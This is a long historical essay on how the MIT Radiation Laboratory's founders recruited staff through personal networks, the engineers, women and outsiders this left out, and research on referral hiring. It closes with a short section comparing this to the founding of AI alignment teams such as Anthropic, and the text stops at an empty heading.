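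By 1945 people from sixty-nine academic institutions had joined the staff. Only fourteen American institutions had a cyclotron built or under way at the end of 1940, so at least fifty-five of the sixty-nine had none. The laboratory had recruited well beyond the cyclotron builders. But an institution counts towards the total even if it sent only one person, so the total does not show how many staff members still came from places like Berkeley, Columbia and Harvard.

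Personal acquaintance probably never helped much in hiring the other 70% of employees. Few physicists would have known dozens of typists, draftsmen or machinists looking for work, so the laboratory must have found most of them in more ordinary ways.

### Who held the senior posts

The laboratory's leadership changed much less than its staff did. DuBridge was director from 1940 to 1945, according to the American Institute of Physics. Rabi led the magnetron group until 1942, then served as an associate director until 1945. Wheeler Loomis, the other associate director, stayed until 1946. Rabi and Loomis were among the first people DuBridge had approached.

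Other early arrivals also rose to leadership positions. White was running the modulator group when Stever joined it in 1941, and Louis Turner, whom Lawrence and DuBridge had visited at Princeton, was head of receivers by August 1943. Rollefson had held a doctorate since 1930, but in 1942 he worked for James Lawson, who was still in his twenties. Rollefson did not resent this and called Lawson remarkably capable.

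A Steering Committee of the directors and division heads met weekly to set priorities and eventually had about twenty members. If the laboratory had chosen them at random from its 1,189 staff members, the thirty founders would have held about half a seat on average. Two founders, DuBridge and Rabi, had seats, and two others, White and Turner, may well have had them too.

DuBridge was already a dean and Rabi a leading physicist, so either might have risen just as far if he had joined in 1942. Lawson better illustrates the advantage of starting early. He had little reputation in 1940, but he solved the laboratory's hardest early problem before most of his later colleagues arrived.

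Later recruits could also get good posts, especially as some founders left for Los Alamos. Marshall became the first director of the laboratory's British branch in 1943, and Tape took charge of its airborne work the following year. Both had joined through personal ties, so promoting later recruits did not always mean promoting people from outside the founders' circle.

### What the founders passed on

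Later recruits found a laboratory that still felt like a university physics department. Moose's Berkeley colleagues had warned him that the politics would be terrible, but he thought there was less of it than at Berkeley. He could walk up to almost anyone and ask how something worked. Rollefson remembered that managers said what they wanted and then left people alone to do it.

The weekly seminars helped spread ideas between groups. At one of them, the theorist Hans Bethe remarked that when two waveguides share a small hole, the energy leaking through it travels in the opposite direction. O'Neal, who needed a better way to connect test equipment to a radar, was too excited to sleep. He returned to the laboratory around midnight and had built a working coupler by morning.

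Purcell, speaking mainly of the early years, attributed the friendly atmosphere to the staff being physicists who trusted one another and admired a good idea whoever had it. He also saw it as a weakness that he and his colleagues would get a rough measurement and move on, whereas "when Bell Labs measures something, it stays measured."

The founders were only partly responsible for this culture. British radar laboratories worked much the same way, and the war gave everyone a reason to hurry. Moose suggested the politics were mild because the laboratory was growing so fast. But Purcell's explanation fits the hiring well, since people who had trained in the same few laboratories would already have agreed on how to work.

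Henry Guerlac, the Rad Lab's own historian, called the laboratory "a physicist's world, run for, and as completely as possible by, physicists" in *Radar in World War II*. He knew the place well and had no obvious motive to make it sound closed to engineers. In 1991 an interviewer read a version of Guerlac's description to Moose and asked whether it was true.

The summary printed above Moose's interview mentions a slight bias towards physicists, but Moose himself saw no great problem. He had been sensitive about his background, but he felt that the physicists accepted him as an engineer and valued his work. He also said that he became more and more of a physicist over the years. He remembered chemists who struggled because they expected everything to come out in chemical terms, and a biologist who did a marvellous job "as a physicist".

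Moose's memories are compatible with Guerlac's description. Guerlac was writing about who ran the laboratory, and all three of its directors were physicists. Moose was describing how the physicists treated engineers. They seem to have treated them well, particularly those who learned to think like physicists. Rollefson noticed no friction either, but his group had few engineers. He admitted that he always thought of everyone at the Rad Lab as a physicist, although he knew it wasn't true.

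The professions also overlapped more than Guerlac's phrase suggests. Purcell's first degree was in electrical engineering, and he said that Bainbridge and several others had a similar background. Engineers had their own networks too. Wilmer Barrow, an MIT electrical engineer, started a radar school for the armed services in 1941 and staffed it partly with people he found nearby. They included Stever, who had just joined the modulator group, and Henry Zimmerman, a young instructor in electrical engineering at MIT.

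Some engineers supervised physicists. O'Neal worked for Frank Gaffney, an engineer with experience in industry who led the test equipment group. A few days after O'Neal's first design went to the manufacturer, he told Gaffney that it needed another position on one of its switches. Gaffney was appalled, because it was too late to change anything. Gaffney also sent O'Neal to a naval air station in ten-degree weather to try the set on an aircraft. O'Neal learned so much in half an hour there that he decided to redesign the set completely.

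## Whom the network left out and what the recruiting cost

Nobody kept a list of the people the founders never considered, so the evidence that they overlooked good scientists comes from a few careers and some staff counts. The disruption caused by recruiting is easier to trace, because the recruits left experiments and students behind.

### Engineers

Edward Bowles, the Microwave Committee's first secretary, helped find rooms for the Rad Lab at MIT. But physicists ran the lab, and Bowles, an electrical engineer, felt increasingly marginalised and was ready to leave by early 1942.

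In April Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked Bowles to assess a critical British report on American radar in the Panama Canal Zone. Stimson liked the result and within days made him an expert consultant, with the office above his own. Bowles argued that radar was no "magic gadget" and would sink submarines only if commanders reorganised their searches around it. In May he proposed a special unit to do this, and the Army Air Forces set one up within days. At least one of the Rad Lab's founders later reached a similar view. Milton White, who headed its airborne division, estimated that radar bombing had achieved about 2% of its theoretical concentration, and he blamed poor operator training and the lack of a way to score results in combat. The laboratory had lost someone who saw early that radar's value depended on how it was used, though Bowles could probably do more about that from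 Washington.

Most of the evidence that Edward Bowles was excluded concerns how he felt. He recorded an interview about his wartime work in 1982, but SNAC's archive catalogue entry, *Oral history interview with Edward Lindley Bowles, 1982 June 30* (1982), lists it as untranscribed. He had other reasons to be unhappy, since he and Vannevar Bush had been rivals in MIT's electrical engineering department since the 1920s and Bush was now in charge of the NDRC. MIT's physicists had grounds for complaint too, because few of the twenty or so people on the laboratory's Steering Committee came from MIT.

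Other engineers did well. John Trump, also an MIT electrical engineer, succeeded Bowles as the committee's secretary and later ran the laboratory's British branch. Melville Eastham, the founder of the instrument company General Radio, led the 73-person navigation group that developed Loran, a radio navigation system that covered about 30% of the Earth's surface by the end of the war.

Some of the companies' representatives on the Microwave Committee raised a more serious objection after Pearl Harbor. They opposed enlarging the laboratory, arguing that it was intruding on industry's business and was not properly set up for engineering. They had a commercial motive, but they were partly right. Manufacturers found that copying a prototype's physical design did not reproduce its performance, and they often had to re-engineer the equipment extensively. Alfred Loomis wanted the laboratory to see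 its designs through to production, and the committee sided with him, recommending several times as many scientists and engineers. Peter Galison's *Physics Between War and Peace* describes a lasting change in the profession, in which physicists who had once needed only a handful of technicians formed a close alliance with scientifically trained engineers. The founders and their colleagues seem to have learned from starting with too few such engineers.

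### Women

In August 1945 the Rad Lab had 3,897 employees, of whom 1,407 (36%) were women who were not staff members. Women's share of the whole workforce was slightly higher than the 36% historians usually give, because that figure omits any women among the 1,189 scientists and engineers.

The laboratory employed about as many women in technical jobs traditionally done by men as in secretarial and clerical jobs. The draft had taken so many male technicians, draftsmen and mechanics that it began training women to replace them. The laboratory could evidently teach the work to people with no cyclotron experience when it had to.

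Women were much rarer among the staff members. Six are known by name: Pauline Morrow Austin and the astronomer Henrietta Swope on Loran, Yael Dowker in the antenna group, Wang Ming-chen in theory, Dorothy Gillette in experimental systems, and Monica Healea. There were probably others, since no historian has published a full count. Margaret Rossiter, who wrote the standard history of American women scientists, concluded that the wartime research agency above the NDRC "grossly underutilized its women scientists" and often gave them administrative work, but she did not survey the Rad Lab's staff.

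The makeup of the founding cohort is weak evidence of whether Lawrence and his friends overlooked women. All thirteen of the founders named earlier were men, but physics had few women. If women made up 3 or 4% of American physicists, someone choosing thirty physicists at random would have picked no women between 29% and 40% of the time.

The universities had already done much of the excluding. Princeton, one of the first places Lawrence and DuBridge looked for recruits, did not admit women to its graduate school until 1961, so few women could have built a cyclotron there or made the friends who might later recommend them.

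But relying on friends could also exclude women who were close at hand. Jerrold Zacharias came to the Rad Lab from Hunter College, then a women's college. Rabi knew him because he did research at Columbia, and there is no sign that anyone asked whether Hunter had other physicists who could help. By 1945, small numbers were a weaker excuse. At 3%, a staff of 1,189 would have included about 36 women, six times as many as are known by name.

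### Foreign-born, Black and less well-connected scientists

The laboratory recruited physicists born abroad, including Rabi (Austria-Hungary), Hans Bethe (Germany) and Wang (China). Citizenship was a bigger obstacle than birthplace, because radar was a military secret and the services were wary of foreigners, especially those from enemy countries.

Victor Weisskopf's case helps separate the effect of the security rules from that of the network. DuBridge had helped bring him to Rochester in 1937 and knew how good he was, but Weisskopf did not follow him to MIT. He was not yet an American citizen in 1940, which is a likelier explanation than a lack of connections. He went to Los Alamos in 1943. Britain had similar restrictions. Otto Frisch, a refugee from Austria, could not work on radar at Birmingham, which left him free to think about uranium.

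Several barriers could affect the same person. Gertrude Scharff Goldhaber had a doctorate in physics from Munich and lived in Urbana, where the Rad Lab recruited Norman Ramsey and Wheeler Loomis. Her husband, Maurice, was on the Illinois faculty, and the university had rules against employing relatives, so she worked in his laboratory without pay. Loomis, his department head, must have known of her. But she was a German-born refugee who had moved to Illinois from England in 1939 and was not yet an American citizen. The security rules would probably have kept her out even if Loomis had recommended her.

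Most of the exclusion of Black scientists happened long before 1940. Only a handful of Black Americans had doctorates in physics, and segregation confined most Black academics to colleges without the money for a cyclotron. Warren Henry, who earned his doctorate at Chicago in 1941 and taught at Tuskegee, worked on radar at MIT later in the war. His case alone cannot show how many Black scientists applied to the laboratory or how fairly it treated them.

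The network itself probably mattered most for physicists at small colleges, since nationality, sex and race don't explain why nobody called them. The NDRC knew where many of them worked. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, Frank Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities in the summer of 1940 to ask about their scientific staff and facilities, while James Conant approached about fifty that were equipped for advanced research. An aide compiled the replies into a directory that the NDRC called its "bible". There is no sign that Lawrence asked for the directory, though he could have.

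The National Roster of scientists, a formal alternative to recruiting through friends, was also still not fully working in April 1941, six months after Lawrence began recruiting. Bush then paid for a separate register at the National Research Council, with more careful evaluations of the people on it. The new register supports Lawrence's preference for people whose work somebody had judged, but it also shows that the government could organise such judgments without relying on one man's friends.

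Five of the laboratory's first twenty staff later won Nobel Prizes, which counts in the network's favour. But so did Jack Steinberger, whom the Army sent to the Rad Lab. He had come from Germany as a boy and had only a bachelor's degree in chemistry when he joined the Army. The founders would not have thought of calling him in 1940, when he was nineteen. His case suggests that the Army could sometimes find talent that the founders' friends would have missed.

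### The draft

The draft made it more valuable to know someone at a war laboratory. According to the National Academies, draft officials at first tended to induct young scientists and engineers indiscriminately. Later they were sympathetic to requests to defer people whom war laboratories needed. The Rad Lab was an influential employer that could make this request for its young physicists, but an equally good physicist at a small college might end up in the infantry.

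Deferments were never completely secure. In the spring of 1944 the head of the draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty men from the laboratory. Fifty was only about 4% of the number of scientists and engineers it had a year later, but it would have been two-thirds of the Loran group, and microwave radar depended heavily on young specialists. Karl Compton complained to the War Department that morale had reached "an all-time low", and Bush's intervention kept the men at MIT. The founders could hardly have avoided this problem by recruiting older scientists, who often lacked training in the new techniques.

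### Edwin McMillan and element 94

Edwin McMillan's move to MIT interrupted important work on elements heavier than uranium. In May 1940 he and Philip Abelson, a former Berkeley student visiting on holiday, spent about two weeks proving that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces element 93, which McMillan named neptunium. The isotope they found has a half-life of 2.3 days and undergoes beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron. The extra proton turns element 93 into element 94, so McMillan knew his samples had to contain element 94.

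Before Abelson left, he and McMillan looked for the new element in a large sample, which they processed in a platinum dish about a foot across, but the results were inconclusive. McMillan recalled that he then tried to interest other people in the search and ended up working alone. By the autumn he had done enough chemistry to be fairly sure that he had a new element, but then Lawrence sent him to MIT.

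Glenn Seaborg, a young Berkeley chemist, wrote to McMillan asking to take over the work. McMillan expected to be away for a long time, so he had little reason to refuse. They corresponded for about a month, partly because some of the notes McMillan had left were hard to find, and stopped when the subject became secret. In February 1941, three months after McMillan left, Seaborg, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl identified element 94 chemically. They later named it plutonium, a name McMillan had also thought of.

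The interruption therefore delayed the field very little and may even have sped it up. McMillan had been working alone while also looking for a long-lived form of beryllium and planning the power supply for the 184-inch cyclotron. Seaborg had collaborators and could concentrate on the problem. McMillan lost the chance to finish his own discovery, although he and Seaborg shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

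The beryllium project suffered more. McMillan left his samples with Sam Ruben, a Berkeley chemist, who continued measuring them until he died in a laboratory accident with phosgene, a poisonous gas. McMillan wrote up the results only after he returned in 1945.

Lawrence could not have known that the search for element 94, the plutonium later used in the Nagasaki bomb, would go so smoothly without McMillan, and he had some reason to think the search mattered. McMillan and Abelson had recognised that their work had military implications, and people probably connected with the government's Uranium Committee had criticised them for publishing it. Louis Turner, whom Lawrence and DuBridge visited at Princeton, had also suggested that spring that element 94 might be a source of atomic energy, and had agreed to hold back his paper. In McMillan and Turner, Lawrence was recruiting for radar two of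 the people who had thought hardest about element 94.

In return, the Rad Lab got nine months of McMillan's time. His inventions there came to little, and his most useful contribution was running the flight tests. He enjoyed them and was good at finding weaknesses in the equipment, but another capable experimenter could probably have done the job. In August 1941 Lawrence moved him again, to a Navy underwater sound laboratory in San Diego, where he invented a small towed device that repeated sonar signals so that operators could practise without a real submarine.

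The best argument for sending McMillan to MIT is that radar was an urgent need in 1940 and an atomic bomb was still speculative. Berkeley also had other people, including Seaborg, who could continue his experiment. Lawrence could lend McMillan because his laboratory was so strong, but many of the universities he recruited from had no one like Seaborg to take over.

### The universities that lost staff

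Cornell's nuclear physics group shrank in stages. After Robert Bacher left for the Rad Lab, Gerald Tape continued his own cyclotron research until February 1942, according to the IEEE History Center, and then followed him to MIT. At Illinois, the department head, Wheeler Loomis, left about two months after Ramsey, a new associate.

Graduate students had to find new supervisors. Stever, who finished his doctorate, considered himself fortunate that Victor Neher had passed him on to William Pickering. Students who could not find a suitable supervisor are less likely to appear in the laboratory's oral histories.

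The NDRC had foreseen these problems. In 1940 its planners considered setting up large central laboratories staffed from universities and industry, but decided that this would take too long and disrupt the training of scientists. Bush preferred contracts that let researchers stay where they were, and still did in December 1941. The Rad Lab was an early exception, though its founders' short-lived plan to have staff work part-time at their home institutions was closer to what Bush wanted.

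The war would have emptied physics departments anyway, through the draft if not through research. The Rad Lab took some physicists a year or more earlier, and it took established teachers, whom the draft might well have left alone. Some physicists were also reluctant to return to their old working conditions. They had grown used to ordering whatever instruments they needed, and university administrators doubted they would go back to heavy teaching loads, poor equipment and low pay.

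### From MIT to Los Alamos

By 1943 the Rad Lab was losing founders to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb. At least four of the thirteen known founders, Bainbridge, McMillan, Alvarez and Ramsey, worked there before the war ended. Bacher, who had joined the Rad Lab soon after the founders, left for Los Alamos in mid-1943.

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, recruited much as Lawrence had. He knew McMillan well from Berkeley, and they had ridden together in the mountains around Oppenheimer's New Mexico ranch in the mid-1930s. McMillan was helping to plan the new laboratory before anyone had chosen its site.

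Oppenheimer approached Ramsey in person in the spring of 1943. The year before, the Rad Lab had sent Ramsey to Washington, where he worked in Bowles's office. Ramsey told Hoddeson that he agreed to go to Los Alamos, but that Oppenheimer asked him to keep quiet until General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had arranged his release. Meanwhile he was to start tests for Los Alamos at a Navy proving ground. He expected this to take about a week.

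Bowles would not let Ramsey go. He and Groves were both used to getting their way, and Ramsey thought each was more worried about losing the argument than about losing him. Their requests went back and forth through Stimson all summer, without anyone asking Ramsey what he wanted. By the end of it he was secretly spending about two days a week on the tests. Bowles finally asked him, and Ramsey said he wanted to go. To save face, Bowles kept him on his own payroll, and Ramsey reached Los Alamos that autumn. The two officials had taken about six months to release him, although an acquaintance had recruited him in a single conversation.

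The Rad Lab and Los Alamos competed with each other for staff from the same small profession. The National Academies report that the air war over Britain in the spring of 1943 made radar Bush's most urgent project, and that he had to divert physicists and engineers whom Los Alamos badly needed. By the end of the war the two laboratories had scientific staffs of similar size, about 1,200 at the Rad Lab and 1,400 at Los Alamos.

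When Bacher and Bainbridge left, the Rad Lab had to replace them as division heads, and it drew partly on the same network. Bainbridge's division, which developed radar for ground forces and ships, later passed to Raymond Herb and then to Jabez Street, who had helped Bainbridge build the Harvard cyclotron. The network was large enough to supply successors, but relying on it kept the makeup of the leadership much the same.

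### The concentration of research at a few universities

The same few universities also received much of the government's research money. MIT's contracts with the wartime research agency were worth $106.8 million, 23% of the agency's research spending, and 94% of MIT's government contracts supported the Rad Lab. During the war, Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia argued that the government was favouring large companies and a handful of elite universities. He proposed a new federal agency to spread the work more widely, a plan Bush opposed.

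The usual defense of concentrating the work is that there was no time to spread it out, and for radar this is convincing. Ramsey pointed out that the Rad Lab's groups were all making parts of the same device, so they had to meet to make sure the parts fitted together. Coordinating by letter between a dozen campuses would have been much slower, and secrets would have been harder to keep.

This argument justifies putting the laboratory in one place, but it doesn't justify choosing the staff from one circle, because the founders could have brought strangers to MIT as easily as friends once they had found them. The need for speed explains why they called their friends in October 1940. It is a weaker excuse for filling senior posts from the same group in 1943, when the laboratory had more than a thousand staff whose work its leaders could judge directly.

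Concentrating the work at MIT also had effects that outlasted the war. When the Rad Lab closed, MIT started a new electronics laboratory with 26 of its former staff and a million dollars' worth of surplus equipment. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found in 2023 that electronics patenting in Middlesex County, which includes Cambridge, rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and was still ten times its prewar level in 1960. Scientists from sixty-nine academic institutions had worked at the Rad Lab, but MIT and its neighbours kept much of the benefit.

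In the autumn of 1944, Rabi worried that Bell Laboratories would end up as the only group that understood the new technology, so he proposed publishing what the Radiation Laboratory had learned. About 250 staff members stayed on to write and edit a 28-volume series, which became a standard reference for physicists and electronics engineers. Small colleges could buy the books but still had to find money for a laboratory in which to use them.

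## What research on referral hiring and founding teams shows

The Rad Lab had no comparison group of physicists hired through advertisements or the National Roster, so its record cannot show how much it gained from recruiting through friends. Economists and sociologists have measured the effects of referral hiring, in which employers hire people their staff know and recommend. They have mostly studied ordinary jobs in places like call centres and supermarkets, where many people do the same task and their results are easy to compare.

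### Do referred workers perform better?

*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) used personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants had similar skills to other applicants but were more likely to get an offer and to accept it. Referred workers were about as productive as their colleagues on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents.

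Other studies disagree about performance. One found that referred call centre workers did better than their colleagues, and another that referred bank tellers did worse. Pallais and Sands (2016) point out in *Why the Referential Treatment?* that all these results could occur even if referrals are informative. An employer who trusts a referral may hire someone with a weaker CV because of it. That person may then do no better than a colleague with a stronger CV and no referral, so comparing the two would make the referral look uninformative.

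To avoid this problem, Pallais and Sands hired workers themselves. In 2013 they used oDesk, an online labour market, to recruit low-wage workers in the Philippines. They asked experienced workers to recommend others, invited a random sample of workers to apply, and hired everyone in both groups who applied at $3 an hour or less. Their three experiments involved 1,266 people, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*.

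Four months after the first experiment, the researchers offered the same people another job under a different company name. The referrers had no connection with this company. The job was to answer questions about three musicians' Twitter accounts every day for five days. Referred workers submitted their answers on 76% of days, 11 percentage points more than non-referred workers, and 82% applied to continue, 20 points more than non-referred workers. Adjusting for their CVs barely changed either gap, so the referrers must have known something that wasn't on the CVs.

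This extra knowledge did little to improve hiring, though. Pallais and Sands used data from their first experiment to simulate an employer who hires the more promising half of the applicants. The whole pool submitted work 71% of the time. Applicants chosen by CV alone would have submitted it 78.5% of the time. Also considering referrals would have raised that rate only to 79.1%, while reducing the share of non-referred applicants who got a job from 39% to 9%.

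An oDesk CV includes ratings from previous employers, which makes it much more useful than a National Roster card, so Lawrence would probably have gained more from referrals than this simulated employer did. The result still suggests that referrals help less when an employer has other good information, such as a record of people's work.

### How a referral can help

*Social Capital at Work* (Fernandez, Castilla and Moore, 1998), a study of hiring at a phone centre, distinguished three possible benefits of referral hiring for an employer: a "richer pool" of applicants, a "better match" between worker and job, and "social enrichment", the advantage of having a friend at work. Later experiments have separately tested some of the mechanisms behind these benefits.

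The Twitter experiment is good evidence that referrers know useful things about the people they recommend, but some referrers are much better judges than others. When one referrer had submitted work 10 percentage points more often than another in the first experiment, that referrer's recruits submitted work about 3 points more often four months later, at a different company. People recommended by the worst-performing fifth of referrers did worse than people with no referral.

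Workers with stronger ties to their referrers had less experience and fewer degrees, but performed somewhat better than expected from their CVs. People seem willing to recommend a close friend who looks unimpressive on paper because they know the friend will do the job.

A friend inside a firm can describe the job honestly to candidates, so people who would dislike it don't apply and those who join are less likely to leave. Pallais and Sands could not test this, because their referrers knew almost nothing about the tasks when they recommended people. Still, 68% of the referred workers they invited applied, compared with 6% of the random sample. The referred workers were more active on oDesk, which probably explains some of this gap, but a friend's recommendation may also have made an unfamiliar employer seem trustworthy. The Rad Lab's recruiters relied on that kind of trust when secrecy kept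 them from describing the work.

Referral programmes can also reduce turnover among workers who were not referred. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly chose which stores in a European grocery chain would introduce a programme. The trial covered 238 stores, according to the Max Planck Institute's *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (2018). The programmes reduced staff turnover by 15%. Referred workers stayed longer than others, but most of the reduction came from non-referred workers, who stayed longer where there was a programme. The best-supported explanation is that staff liked having a say in hiring.

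A referrer whose reputation depends on a recruit may choose more carefully, and the recruit may work harder to avoid embarrassing a friend. Pallais and Sands tested only the second effect. They sent some referrers daily reports on their recruits and hinted that a promotion depended on the results. They promised the other recruits that their referrers would never see their results. The monitored recruits submitted work more often, by 3.6 percentage points, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With a standard error of 4.2 points, the experiment does not rule out a slightly negative effect or a benefit of about 12 points.

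The referrers had made their choices before they heard about the monitoring. In an earlier experiment, Lori Beaman and Jeremy Magruder found that employees recommended better workers when their own pay depended on how the recruits performed. But in the grocery chain, larger bonuses increased the number of referrals and lowered their quality.

People tend to know others with similar training and habits, which can make it easier for a referrer and a recruit to work together. In their third experiment, Pallais and Sands asked pairs of workers to write slogans for public service announcements. Each partner had a different requirement, such as that the slogan be three words long or in capital letters, so the pair had to talk to each other to satisfy both. Referred workers did substantially better with their own referrer than with somebody else's. Working well together would help a laboratory whose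 groups are all building parts of one radar set, but resemblance also affects who gets recommended.

### Whom people recommend

Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2016), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, ran a recruitment drive in Malawi for an organisation that needed survey interviewers and wanted more women. Applicants who answered posters took a test, and the researchers then asked each to recommend one other person. They told some applicants to recommend a man and others to recommend a woman, and let the rest choose either.

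Women made up 38% of the people who answered the posters but only 30% of those applicants recommended when they could recommend either a man or a woman. Men recommended a woman 23% of the time, and women did so 43% of the time. The men did know suitable women. When the researchers required them to recommend a woman, they found someone as often as men required to recommend a man, and the women they recommended were just as likely to qualify.

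Men who could recommend either a man or a woman chose women no more often when part of their fee depended on the candidate qualifying (21%) than when the fee was fixed (23%). Asking only women for recommendations was not an obvious solution either, because their candidates qualified about 10 percentage points less often, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The Malawi figures give a rough idea of what happens when recruits go on to recommend others. Suppose that everyone recommends one person at the rates above and the employer hires them all. If *w* is the proportion of women in one round, the proportion in the next is

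0.23(1 − *w*) + 0.43*w* = 0.23 + 0.20*w*.

A group that starts with no women reaches 23% women in the next round and 28% in the one after, and eventually settles just below 29%. A group that starts at 38% falls to 31% and then also settles just below 29%. On these assumptions, the sex of the first members hardly matters after two rounds, but the share of women stays below the 38% that posters attracted. The share would be much lower in a field like physics in 1940, where most men knew few women they could recommend.

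Men can lose out in the same way. At the call centre Fernandez and Sosa studied in *Gendering the job*, men were less likely than women to receive referrals.

People also recommend those who can return the favour. In *Job Referrals and Strategic Network Formation*, Witte (2018) gave people in Addis Ababa repeated opportunities to work and to refer their neighbours. Workers relied on reciprocity when choosing whom to refer, which reduced productivity and kept excluding people with few connections. The same could happen in a research field where someone who recommends a recruit this year may need a post from the recruit's supervisor the next.

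### How many people a small group can reach

Founders who know the same people can reach far fewer candidates than they might expect. Suppose six founders of a research group each name 20 suitable people, for a total of 120 names. If the founders trained in the same few laboratories and 60% of the names are duplicates, they reach only 120 × 0.4 = 48 different people.

The first founder to make a list contributes 20 new names, and the other five add 28, an average of fewer than six each. A seventh founder from the same circle would probably add even fewer, while one from an unrelated field might add nearly 20. If 10% of the names were duplicates, three founders from different fields would reach 54 people, more than the 48 reached by the original six.

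Duplicates are still useful because an average of 2.5 founders can vouch for each of the 48 people. The extra judgments add more reliability if each founder has seen the person work than if they are all repeating what the same supervisor told them.

Acquaintances are a good source of new names because their networks overlap less with one's own, according to an MIT News report on experiments at LinkedIn. In the experiments, which covered more than 20 million people between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied its suggestions of people to connect with, so some users formed more weak ties and others more strong ones. Karthik Rajkumar, a computational social scientist at LinkedIn, and four colleagues analysed the results.

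The researchers measured the overlap between two connected people as

*M* / (*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2),

where *M* is the number of contacts they share and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are their total numbers of contacts. The 2 removes the pair themselves. Two physicists with 50 contacts each, 20 of them shared, would have an overlap of 20/78, or 26%. If they shared only five, it would be about 5%.

In the randomised comparison, weak ties were more likely than strong ties to lead to jobs, although simple correlations had suggested the opposite. A new connection was most likely to lead to a job at the contact's employer when the two people had a moderate number of mutual contacts, and beyond about ten, additional ones made it less likely. Connections between people who rarely messaged each other also led to more jobs than those between people who messaged often. The correlations may have been misleading because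 close contacts have similar careers and would often end up at the same employer anyway.

The LinkedIn experiments measured who moved jobs, not whether employers had hired well. Pallais and Sands found that recommendations from close friends were more informative than those from acquaintances. A founder could ask acquaintances for names and then seek a recommendation from someone who has worked closely with each candidate.

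### The influence of founders and the mix of a team

Founders also affect how an organisation manages people after hiring them. In *Building the Iron Cage* (1999), James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They found that the founders' original plans for choosing staff, keeping them and controlling their work helped predict how heavily a firm relied on managers and administrators years later. The proportion of women among a firm's first employees also helped predict this.

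*Labor Pains* (2001) found that more employees left when a firm's leaders changed its approach to employment, especially those who had been there longest. Founders who plan to recruit through friends at first and more openly later should therefore expect some resistance. But the evidence is observational, and some of the persistence in firms' approaches may reflect the kind of business each was in.

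Roger Guimerà and colleagues examined Broadway musicals and papers in four scientific fields in *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (2005). In ecology, economics and social psychology, teams that published in higher-impact journals tended to have more experienced members but fewer pairs who had worked together before. An Zeng and colleagues similarly found in *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research* (2021) that papers were more original on average when team members had collaborated less before, and that this association was stronger in larger teams.

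These results weaken the case for hiring only one's own collaborators when other experienced people are available. Rabi's molecular beam physicists gave the Rad Lab's founding cohort some of this mix of collaborators and other experienced people. But neither study shows that breaking up a successful team would improve its work. Strangers may come together because one of them already has a new idea, so the originality may precede the team.

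### From ordinary firms to research groups

The findings about overlap and resemblance probably apply best to the Radiation Laboratory, because they depend more on who knows whom than on the job. Overlap may be even greater in a small research field, where people attend the same conferences and train under the same supervisors.

It is harder to say whether referrals are more informative in research. Pallais and Sands excluded anyone who had ever worked in the same room as their referrer, but working closely together is what makes a research supervisor's opinion so valuable. Bainbridge knew far more about the work of Purcell, his former student, than most oDesk workers could know about a friend's. But researchers also have publications that strangers can read, so an employer has less need of a friend's opinion. Of the referral studies, Burks and colleagues come closest to measuring research,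 with data on patents in high-tech firms. Referred employees produced more patents, though this may be because they joined teams that were already producing more.

The outcomes that matter also differ. Submitting answers on time is a reasonable measure of an online assistant, but a research group needs people who can solve new problems. Lower turnover saves a call centre a lot of money, but a group of six may care more about avoiding one bad appointment.

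The referral studies also mostly compare averages, and an average difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence about whether referrals would find or miss someone as exceptional as James Lawson.

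## Staffing AI alignment teams from close research networks

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Others study what happens inside a model, test whether it will deceive its users, or build monitors to catch it misbehaving. Alignment is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse and government policy.

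By rough estimates, the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, and the number doing technical research grew from about 300 to about 600. The total doubled about every two years, whereas the Rad Lab's scientific staff doubled every ten and a half months. But several of the best-known alignment groups began much as the Rad Lab did, with people who had already worked together.

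### Anthropic's seven founders

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in December 2020 with five colleagues, and the seven founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. More OpenAI staff soon followed. In a Stanford business school interview (McDowell, 2026), Daniela Amodei said she had known two of the others, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, for about 15 years. Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish had been roommates, and McCandlish had worked with Kaplan at Stanford. All five colleagues had reported to one or both of the Amodeis at OpenAI.

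Anthropic published a recorded conversation in which its founders described how the group had formed. Daniela Amodei had worked for Greg Brockman at the payments company Stripe, and when he was starting OpenAI, she told him that her brother Dario was the smartest person she knew. Dario Amodei drew in Kaplan, a physics professor, by showing him results from AI models until he was convinced. Kaplan thought he had then helped recruit McCandlish. Olah had met Dario Amodei and Kaplan when he was 19, and later sat at the desk next to Amodei's at Google. Jack Clark, then a journalist, had tried to interview Dario Amodei in 2015.

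Anthropic's founding team formed through personal connections, much as Lawrence and DuBridge brought in Rabi, who brought in Ramsey, but it took years, and for most of that time nobody was trying to start a company. By the time they left OpenAI, the founders had worked together on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models, and on the contentious question of how to release GPT-2. They had seen more of one another's work than most employers see of a candidate's. Their professional backgrounds also varied more than their friendships suggest, since the seven included physicists, engineers, a former journalist and a literature graduate, Daniela Amodei.

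She advises people choosing a co-founder to go on holiday together first and share a room. For later staff, she said she looked for curious, smart people who wanted to learn and help. She thought that description fit every start-up job except engineer. The founders could not have judged most of their later staff from years of friendship. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a newsletter item, puts the company at roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, more than the Rad Lab had at its peak.

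### METR and the UK AI Security Institute

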